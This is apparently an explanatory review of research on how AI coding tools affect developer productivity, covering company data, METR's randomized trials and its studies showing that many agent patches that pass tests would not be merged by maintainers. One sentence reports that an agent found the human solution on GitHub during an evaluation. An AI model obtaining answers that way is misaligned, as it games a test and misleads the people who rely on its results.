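Cui and colleagues studied code completion, and coding agents may have quite different effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limiting their use. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

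Some of that increase might have happened without AI, and developers chose when to adopt it and how much to use. Early adopters submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had AI, so comparing users with non-users would have greatly exaggerated its effect.

He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then adjusted for how output changed among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 when she adopts AI, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

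The size of the effect depends heavily on how one makes this adjustment.

| Estimate | Factor by which pull requests rose |
|---|---|
| Average per active developer, early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09 |
| Same developer before and after, at April 2026 levels of AI use | 1.72 |
| Same, after removing changes that all developers shared each month | 1.46 |
| Same developer before and after, averaged over all months of AI use | 1.42 |
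| Same, after removing changes that all developers shared each month | 1.22 |
| Adopters compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

He and colleagues prefer 1.46. Neither figure in the last row is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but they argue that the stricter methods used there understate an effect that grows with use. Output rose steeply across the company in early 2026, and those methods count the rise as an effect of the time period instead of AI. If better models or more skilled use of AI caused the rise, the stricter methods leave out part of AI's effect. If deadlines or pressure to meet the target caused it, the less strict methods overstate AI's effect. The company's data can't show what caused the rise.

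The preferred estimate also combines two parts that differ in reliability. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more:

exp(0.11 + 0.27) ≈ 1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.46.

The 12% is the better supported part, since output showed no upward trend before adoption, but it could be too high if people tended to adopt AI in the month they started a busy project. The larger part is based on a correlation between output and the amount of AI-written code a developer had accumulated. Developers who submit more pull requests accumulate more of that code whether or not it makes them faster, so He and colleagues trust the direction of this relationship more than its size.

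Heilman and colleagues studied 16,223 Microsoft engineers and found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. But an engineer with a lot to do in a given week might use AI more and submit more pull requests even if AI saved her no time.

### Were the extra pull requests real work?

A target for the number of pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller ones. He et al. looked for signs of this but found that pull requests had grown. The median size rose from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points.

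This is good evidence against simple splitting, but it isn't conclusive. Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job, as METR's trial weakly suggested. If a change that takes 35 lines by hand takes 122 with AI, a developer can split it into two pull requests of 61 lines, each still larger than the handwritten version.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the company's target, since output barely changed when the company announced the target and increased for each developer only when that person started using AI. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. Developers were active on about one more day per month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

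The extra work also wasn't mainly routine maintenance. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall. The increase in bug fixes could be good or bad, since the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code. The classification also relies partly on pull request titles, which AI tools write more uniformly than people do.

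Output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, where the estimate is compatible with no effect. METR's trial took place in old, large projects, so this pattern makes its result less surprising. However, the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference in output gains.

### More code to review

The company's number of pull requests tripled while its number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

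He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but they also report that it drifted down from 91% to 85%, which means the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Even a stable merge rate would be weak evidence of stable quality if reviewers had become less demanding. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but developers don't revert every faulty change, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

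Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing numbers of pull requests may lead teams to adopt AI review. If so, part of the measured gain in output depends on people reviewing less of the code themselves.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold.

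### From writing code to shipping a product

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and measured their output at several stages. It estimated the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

| Measure of output | Factor after adopting all three |
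|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A report on the same developers could therefore truthfully claim a 180% increase in commits or a 30% increase in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to a weak link. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that the parts work together and judge whether the product is ready. If AI doubles the supply of code but reviewers can't check any more than before, most of the extra code waits for review.

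Their model makes this precise. Suppose AI multiplies output at one stage by A, while human effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by the factor

G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

Here θ measures how strongly the next stage responds to a small increase in what it receives, and σ measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The pattern in the data fits a σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that replacement is difficult. If θ is 0.5, for example, multiplying the supply of code by 2.8 gives

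G = [0.5 × 2.8^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24.

In the formula, multiplying the earlier stage's output by 1.4 gives 1.14, and even an unlimited supply gives only 1.26. Making the earlier stage more productive therefore soon stops helping much unless the next stage improves too. The formula leaves out the fact that developers can spend some of the time they save on review and testing.

The weak-link model fits the results, but other explanations are possible. A team that publishes a release every month may keep doing so and put more features in each one, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Wordier code may also account for much of the increase in lines.

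Developers in this study also chose when to adopt AI. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They chose comparison developers from the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They also matched on activity over the previous 12 weeks and checked whether the method produced false effects for coding tools that don't use AI.

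Matching can't identify developers who adopt an agent because they are about to start a new project. Their commits would jump at once, with or without the agent, but the project might not reach a release for months. The estimates for code and commits would be too high, and the drop from commits to releases would look steeper than it is.

The estimate for code completion can be checked against the randomized company experiments. Demirer and colleagues found a 36% increase in commits, which is higher than the experiments' estimate of a 26% increase in completed tasks but well within the confidence interval of that estimate. This gives some support to the method, though not specifically to its much larger estimates for agents.

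Demirer and colleagues measured both the number of new apps and how much people used them on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, hasn't risen on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps attracts almost no users.

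The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a long time to find them. The result covers only new apps in public stores, so it can't show whether AI has helped developers improve existing products or build software that companies use internally.

### The share of code that AI writes

The share of a company's code that AI writes doesn't measure the productivity gain from AI. If a developer who writes 100 functions a month starts having AI write 29 of them and writes the other 71 herself, the AI share is 29% but her output is unchanged. She may have saved time, or prompting and correcting the AI may have taken as long as writing the 29 functions herself.

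The share of code written by AI would translate directly into extra output only if people kept writing as much code as before and all the AI's code was additional. Total output would then grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the AI share. A share of 29% would mean 41% more code, and a share of 90% would mean ten times as much.

Measured gains in output are far smaller than AI's share of the code might suggest. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million commits. In *Who is using AI to code?*, they estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Yet Utrecht University's summary of their research, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, reports a productivity gain of only 3.6% by the end of 2024. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were labelled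 as AI-authored by April 2026, while output per developer had roughly doubled.

Programmers who use AI for more of their code don't necessarily benefit more from it. In the research by Daniotti and colleagues, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for experienced ones, but only the experienced programmers became more productive. By contrast, less experienced developers gained more in the experiments by Cui and colleagues. Those experiments have the advantage of random assignment, but they covered only company employees using one kind of tool, so both findings could be right for the people studied.

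The share of code written by AI can also understate AI's usefulness. If a developer asks a chatbot to explain an error and then fixes it herself, AI has written none of her code but may have saved her an hour.

### Combining the studies

Maier and colleagues pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025, including METR's trial and the company experiments. Some studies measured minutes and others counted commits, so Maier and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The pooled effect was 0.33 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

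An effect size (g) of 0.33 doesn't mean a 33% gain, because g measures the difference between groups in standard deviations. A saving of 20 minutes gives a g of about 1 if completion times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, but about 0.5 if the standard deviation is 40.

The average also hides enormous variation. Maier and colleagues attribute 99% of the variation between estimates to real differences between studies and only 1% to chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.22, which is a standard deviation of about 0.47. If those effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within

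0.33 ± 1.96 × 0.47, or about −0.6 to 1.25,

and roughly a quarter are negative. The average is therefore a poor prediction for any particular team.

Laboratory studies had an average effect of 0.73, compared with 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and neither of the last two differs clearly from zero. All of the laboratory studies measured time, while most of the others counted commits or lines, so the difference could come partly from the measure rather than entirely from AI helping less in real projects.

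Study quality differs along the same lines. Maier and colleagues rated 10 of the 16 estimates at higher risk of bias, including all seven from laboratories and both from the company experiments by Cui and colleagues. The higher-risk estimates averaged 0.50, while the lower-risk ones averaged 0.08 (interval −0.29 to 0.45). With so few studies, that gap could be due to chance, and nobody can tell whether it reflects weaker methods or easier tasks.

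Maier and colleagues also found that the pooled effect hardly changed as they added newer studies, and they suggest that better models may not be the main source of productivity gains. Their sample provides little evidence on this because it ends in 2025, many of its studies used models from the GPT-3 era, and only two used Cursor.

Wittig and colleagues thought the studies varied too much for their results to be averaged. In 45 papers they counted 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it, such as commits, completion time or satisfaction. A typical paper used about five. Even "task completion time" could mean measured minutes, a percentage that developers estimated or a rating on a scale.

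They instead counted how many results favoured AI. Among results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative. Among objective measurements, 55% were positive and 14% negative. These percentages are only a rough guide because some papers contributed several results. But they fit METR's finding that developers can believe AI saved them time when it didn't.

The review also shows that researchers rarely examine why their results might differ from those of other studies. Of the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, 12 discussed no factor that might have influenced their findings, such as experience or task difficulty. The other 15 discussed 44 factors in total, 21 of which appeared only in the paper on METR's trial.

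## The late-2025 follow-up and the developers who would not work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a second, larger trial to measure how AI's effect on developers was changing. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a task while the developer does something else. In February 2026, METR published the results and announced that it was changing the trial's design because it considered the data unreliable (METR, 2026).

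### The results

The trial covered 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. METR assigned tasks the same way as before but paid developers $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

| Group | Developers | Change in completion time | 95% confidence interval |
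|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Negative figures mean tasks took less time with AI allowed. Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so the data are compatible with AI having no effect on either group.

The estimated time saving was larger for the returning developers than for the new recruits, but chance could easily explain the difference. One might have expected the opposite, since AI seems to help more on small, new projects. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses, the two results differ by 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.16. Averaging them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a change in time of about −6%, with an interval from roughly −16% to +5%. TFD ran a regression on all the data METR released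 and also found a saving of 6%.

Chance is a less convincing explanation for the change from +19% to −18%. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors if the two trials are treated as independent, and it would be wider with Lijo's estimate of −25% for the returning developers, which uses a method that measures total hours. But better models are only one possible cause, because only 10 of the original 16 developers came back, they had more experience with AI by then, and they chose new tasks for much lower pay.

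METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It bases this largely on conversations with participants, and calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase. METR's shorter summary, *Progress Report* (2026), uses the phrase "material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the two intervals support on their own.

### Withheld tasks

METR distrusts the data mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before refused to take part if it meant doing half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

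Random assignment can't correct for this, because METR assigns a task only after the developer has submitted it. Suppose a developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI would save 3 hours (5%) on tasks that take 60 of those hours and 24 hours (60%) on the tasks that take the other 40, or 27% overall. If she submits only the first group, the trial will measure a saving of 5%.

The size of the error depends on how much work developers withhold and how much time AI would have saved on it:

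true saving = (1 − w) × s + w × h.

Here w is the withheld share of the work, measured in the hours it would take without AI, s is the saving on submitted tasks and h is the saving on withheld ones. In the table, s is always 5%. In the last column, h is 90%, the saving expected by the developer with the 20-hour tasks.

| Share of hours withheld | True saving if AI saves 60% on withheld work | True saving if AI saves 90% on withheld work |
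|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7% | 8% |
| 10% | 11% | 14% |
| 20% | 16% | 22% |
| 40% | 27% | 39% |

METR's figure of 30 to 50% is a share of developers, not of tasks or hours. If all developers had the same amount of work and 40% of them each withheld a tenth of it, the trial would lose only 4% of the hours, and the error would be two or three percentage points. METR believes that selection affected a minority of tasks, which limits the bias, but it doesn't estimate the share. A few tasks can matter a good deal if they are long, since one 20-hour task counts as much as ten 2-hour ones.

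Developers also decided which tasks to withhold based on how much they expected AI to help. If they judged this about as well as developers did in the first trial, AI could save more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones, but less than the developers expected.

The same doubt applies to the people who refused to join. METR is missing the developers who expect the most from AI, but they are not necessarily the ones it speeds up most. Some may find working without AI unpleasant. One participant compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and walking takes more effort as well as more time.

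### How much the effect varies

Withholding tasks distorts the result only if AI helps more with some tasks than with others. TFD's reanalysis on the Effective Altruism Forum found some sign of this, estimating savings of 12% on tasks with large forecast savings and 5% on the rest. TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls individual results towards the average because each person did a limited number of tasks. The average was 7%, and the highest individual estimate was 25%.

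TFD then made a rough guess at what the trial had missed. It assumed that half of all tasks and half of all developers were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with large forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the highest estimate. These assumptions gave a saving of about 20%.

TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large saving and doesn't present 20% as a best guess. Half is probably too high a share for the missing tasks, and the missing developers probably wouldn't all match the best of those who stayed. But the calculation can't account for people or tasks outside the range that METR observed. If AI does cut some developers' 20-hour tasks to 2 hours, data from people who withheld those tasks won't show it.

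### Unfinished tasks

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted when METR assigned those tasks to be done without AI. In the first trial, developers left almost the same number of tasks unfinished whether or not AI was allowed. In the second, one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed.

Abandoned tasks can hide a large time saving. Suppose each condition has ten tasks, of which eight would take 1 hour by hand and two would take 6. The average by hand is 2 hours. If AI halves the time for every task, the average with AI is 1 hour, a 50% reduction. Now suppose developers abandon the two long tasks whenever they can't use AI. The AI-disallowed average falls to 1 hour, the same as the average with AI, so the measured saving is zero.

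Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects only part of this error. The trial cannot compare work done with and without AI by the developer who finished nothing without it, so for that person it loses the main advantage of randomizing tasks instead of people.

### Timing a developer who runs several agents

Developers also had trouble saying how long a task took when they worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, a task might take 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, the agent runs for 45, and the developer spends 15 checking the result.

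- The elapsed time is 70 minutes, a change of +17%.
- The developer's own working time is 25 minutes, a change of −58%.

The better measure depends on what the developer did during the 45 minutes. If she made normal progress on another task, her working time is close to the time the first task really used up. If she read the news, or kept losing her place as she switched between tasks, the first task used up more time than that. Participants who recorded their time differently could therefore report opposite effects for identical work. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks and developers, since it affects only those who use agents in this way.

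The problem will grow if developers run more agents at once. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined the Claude Code sessions of seven METR staff. The person with the largest estimated time saving averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the other six averaged between about 1.0 and 1.5. METR's trials had developers work on one issue at a time, so the study suggests that the trials may understate what AI can do for people who work in parallel. But one unusual user is weak evidence, and the extra tasks that person completed may have been less valuable.

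The transcript study avoided double counting by dividing the day into 10-minute windows. A window counted as working time if the person typed at least one message in it, and it counted only once however many agents were running. This rule counts no time for someone who spends 20 minutes reading an agent's code without typing anything, which would make the time saving look too large.

### Whether the estimate is a lower bound

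METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps the developers in the trial. Participants withheld some tasks and abandoned others, which supports this conclusion because AI would probably have saved a lot of time on that work. The conclusion covers only participants, so the people who declined to join don't directly affect it, but their absence makes the trial a poor guide to open-source developers in general.

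The choice of tasks could have made the estimate too high. Some participants told METR that, now that they had agents, they took on different kinds of task that suit AI. If they submitted such tasks to the trial, the measured saving would be larger than the saving on the work they used to do. In a footnote to its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) says the tasks in both of its trials probably fall between the work people would choose without AI and the work they would choose with it.

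For example, a developer might consider two small tools each worth 5 hours of her time. Each would take 2 hours with AI, but by hand the first would take 6 and the second 12, so she would build both with AI and neither without it. In the trial, she has an even chance of having to work by hand, so she can expect the first tool to take 4 hours and the second to take 7. She submits only the first. The trial then includes a task she would never have done before AI and omits one she would do today, so its average doesn't represent her work in either period.

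Some participants said that their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in code quality or the amount of documentation and tests. METR doesn't say which condition produced better work, so the time comparison could be biased in either direction. It would understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests when they had AI, and overstate it if they accepted worse code.

The lower pay could also have biased the estimate in either direction. METR thinks that the cut from $150 to $50 an hour made developers less willing to work without AI, which would add to the loss of AI enthusiasts. But it may also have driven away developers who can earn much more elsewhere. If those were experts on old, complicated projects, where AI seems to help least, their absence would make AI look more useful than it is for experienced developers as a whole.

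METR's conclusion is still plausible, because a large minority of developers withheld tasks and said so plainly, while the opposing effects are mostly possibilities of unknown size. But "lower bound" here is a judgement about the likely direction of the bias, not a mathematical limit. Chance could also have made the estimates too favourable, particularly the −18%, which comes from only ten people. Even a true lower bound on time saved would not set a minimum for the value of the extra work.

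### Ways to measure the effect without losing participants

METR lists several possible replacements for its design, including a shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay. A developer who won't give up AI for half of her work over several months might do so for a week. She could still put off the tasks she dreads until the week is over, so researchers would need to ask which tasks she was postponing and how long she expected them to take. Her answers would let researchers estimate w in the formula above instead of guessing it, though they wouldn't recover the missing results.

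Paying people enough could be expensive. At $150 an hour, the roughly 490 hours of work in the first trial would cost about $73,500. Lijo thinks such a trial needs 1,350 issues to detect a 10% effect, which would cost about $405,000 at two hours each. METR points out that trials may become more expensive as AI improves, because working without it will add more hours to each task. A single task that takes 20 hours by hand would cost $3,000.

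Giving everyone the same task would stop participants from withholding work, but it would make the study less realistic, and some might still refuse to work without AI. Giving the control group a restricted chatbot, as Balepur and colleagues did, might attract professional developers who won't give up AI entirely. This design would provide a useful measure of how much an agent adds to a weaker assistant, but it wouldn't measure the total effect of AI.

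Assigning people instead of tasks would reduce withholding but lead to more refusals, and it would also give less precise results. Suppose that, even after adjusting for forecasts, developers' typical times vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale. With 57 developers in two nearly equal groups, the standard error of the difference would be at least

0.4 × √(1/28 + 1/29) ≈ 0.11,

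however many tasks each person completed. The trial could then establish a saving only if its estimate reached about 19%. In METR's second trial, the standard error for the 47 new recruits was about 0.06.

METR's transcript study used records of ordinary work, so nobody had to give up AI and it could include the kind of task that developers withheld from the trial. But it includes little else, because people use an agent where they expect it to help. This selection of tasks probably makes the trial's figure too low and the transcripts' figure too high. For example, someone who works four times as fast during four hours with an agent and then spends four hours in meetings does in 8 hours what would have taken 20 without AI, so they are 2.5 times as fast over the whole day.

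METR compared the language model's estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI with 34 estimates by METR staff. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's, and usually higher. That is accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold speedup from no speedup, but not to detect a 20% change. METR's researcher suggests comparing the method's results with those of a randomized trial to learn how much to correct them.

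Researchers could also pay people whatever they would demand for giving up AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because a language model estimated the salaries and some people's answers exceeded their entire pay. It proposes taking the tools away from some respondents for a month, so that they have a reason to answer carefully. The payment might persuade even enthusiasts to take part. The amount people ask for would still reflect how much they like using AI as well as how much time it saves, and an employee might pay little for a tool that mainly benefits the employer.

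METR's remaining proposals are to use better questionnaires and to run further tests of what agents can do by themselves. Neither measures how long the same person would take with and without AI.

### Evidence since the second trial

METR doesn't appear to have published another randomized trial of developers since February 2026. None is listed through late August in *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research list, or through mid-November in *Notes*, its list of less formal work. Its newer estimates come from observing people who already use AI.

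Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used several standard economic models to argue that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because AI often writes wordier code. Others at METR disagree with the modelling and the conclusion.

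In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), as measured by a combined index of benchmark scores. METR thinks AI assistance probably caused most of the current acceleration, though with significant uncertainty. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

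The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR calls such reports hard to interpret. It also needn't match the 1.9, because people can do far more work without the models improving in proportion.

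Nobody had to work without AI for this investigation, so METR avoided the refusals that spoiled its trial. But without a comparison group, METR had to use trends, interviews and company data to judge how much of the change was due to AI. Outsiders can't fully check that judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

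## Whether code that passes the tests would be merged

A maintainer may reject code that passes every test. METR has published two studies that evaluate the same code with both tests and human review.

### Working code that was not mergeable

One task in METR's August 2025 study was to write a JavaScript function that extracts part of a string by counting grapheme clusters, the units a reader sees as single characters. A family emoji looks like one character, but the computer stores it as several joined together, so JavaScript's built-in function can split it. The developer who originally did the task had written 26 tests for it, including some for emoji with skin tones and for Hindi and Chinese text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent that could not see those tests, wrote a function that passed all of them.

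METR judged that the agent's function behaved identically to the human one but was not mergeable. The agent wrote its own code to count the clusters, although the project already had a function for that, and added unnecessary input checks. Its tests and documentation did not meet the project's standards, and it broke formatting rules. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

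None of these faults changes what the function returns today, but they make the code harder to maintain. If the maintainers change how the project counts clusters, for example, they will also have to find and change the agent's version.

### The August 2025 study

METR gave the agent 18 issues from two projects that had been in its first trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The issues had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR used only issues for which the developer had written tests, and started with the shortest.

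The agent's code passed all of the human's tests 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points). This figure excludes several runs in which the agent found the human's solution on GitHub.

METR's staff then reviewed one randomly chosen submission for each of 15 issues, and did not have time to review the other three issues. Four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was mergeable.

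| Fault | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Each of the 15 submissions had at least three of these faults, so correcting only one kind, such as missing documentation, would not have made any of them mergeable. Telling the agent about a requirement may not be enough either. METR told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, yet 11 of the 15 submissions had the kind of errors these checks are meant to catch.

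METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. That is about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole job. METR's staff made these rough guesses by comparing the agent's code with the human version.

The samples are too small to show that agents' code is almost never mergeable. If a fifth of the agent's submissions were mergeable, a sample of 15 would contain none about 4% of the time (0.8^15 ≈ 0.035). The evidence is weaker for code that passes the tests. Even if half of those submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time (0.5^4 ≈ 0.06). METR's reviewers also weren't maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

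### Maintainers review 296 patches

METR corrected several of these weaknesses in a larger study, published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR took existing patches for these issues by five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5.

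The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they normally would, and either accepted them or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI. It told them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

Maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests were rejecting good code. In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests.

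The original human-written changes, called golden patches, averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 for the issues in the August study.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To measure this, METR mixed 47 golden patches, which had all passed review once, in with the AI patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the golden patches, but rated 85% of them as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR takes this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly a matter of taste.

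If reviewers turn down a third of code that was good enough to merge, an AI model's raw merge rate will look too low. METR therefore divides it by the rate for golden patches:

adjusted merge rate = AI patches merged ÷ golden patches merged.

For example, if maintainers would merge a model's code on 34% of issues, its adjusted rate is 34% ÷ 68%, or 50%. A model that did as well as the golden patches would get 100%.

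On average, the share of issues on which a model passed the tests was 24.2 percentage points higher than its adjusted merge rate, and 34.9 points higher than its raw merge rate. One can recover the underlying averages from these two gaps. If P is the share of issues on which the tests passed and M is the raw merge rate, then

P − M = 34.9 and P − M ÷ 0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives a P of about 58% and an M of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 39% (23 ÷ 58) of the patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the golden patches. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches. Based on the averages, that share is about six in ten before the adjustment and four in ten after it.

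The adjustment assumes that inconsistent reviewing leads maintainers to reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch by mistake. It also relies on only 47 golden patches, so the true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's confidence intervals don't account for this uncertainty. Replacing 68% with those two values gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points, so uncertainty in the baseline is much too small to explain the gap.

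Maintainers rejected some of the patches only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They found that others had passed the tests but broke something else or didn't fix the issue. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores under this standard were still about half their scores on the tests.

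### The gap as a time horizon

METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments.

A sixfold difference in time horizon and a 24-point gap in success rate can describe the same results. In the formula for time horizons, β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 0.4, with the base-2 logarithms METR uses, a model with a 50-minute horizon succeeds on a 20-minute task 63% of the time and one with an 8-minute horizon succeeds 37% of the time, a gap of 26 points. When success falls slowly with task length, a moderate change in the success rate changes the 50% time horizon a lot.

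The time horizon estimates are also imprecise because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks and records human times only in broad ranges, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but not about the exact ratio.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, who worked on the study, thinks AI progress quickly closes twofold to tenfold gaps because capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, closing a sixfold gap, or about 2.6 doublings, would take about 8 to 16 months. This estimate holds only if the horizon for mergeable code grows as fast as the horizon for passing tests.

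### Whether merge rates are improving more slowly

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' results by release date and found that adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. It considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models and projects are included. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from METR's standard errors.

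| Results included | Gap between test score and adjusted merge rate, in points | How much more slowly merge rates rose, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 (19 to 30) | 10 (−1 to 20) |
| Leading models only | 21 (15 to 26) | 4 (−20 to 28) |
| scikit-learn | 18 (9 to 27) | −12 (−32 to 8) |
| Sphinx | 23 (15 to 31) | 21 (7 to 36) |
| pytest | 43 (33 to 53) | 24 (3 to 44) |

The gap itself appears in every row, but the difference in the rate of improvement shrinks to 4 points when METR leaves out GPT-5. That model was not the leader on the benchmark at release, and it wrote much lower-quality code than the Claude models. In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores, though chance could explain that.

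Merge rates would rise by fewer percentage points than test scores even if the quality of passing patches stayed the same. METR's figures for adjusted and raw merge rates imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. If maintainers had always accepted 58% of passing patches, the adjusted average, merge rates would have risen by about 16 points a year (0.58 × 28). The observed rise was slightly faster, so the data are not evidence that passing patches were becoming less mergeable.

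Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes much further than METR and argues that merge rates had stopped rising. It compared three descriptions of METR's five data points: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. To test each description, it left out one model, fitted the description to the other four, and scored it by the squared error of its prediction for the missing merge rate.

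| Description of merge rates | Score |
|---|---|
| Rising line | 0.0129 |
| One step up, then flat | 0.0117 |
| No change | 0.0100 |

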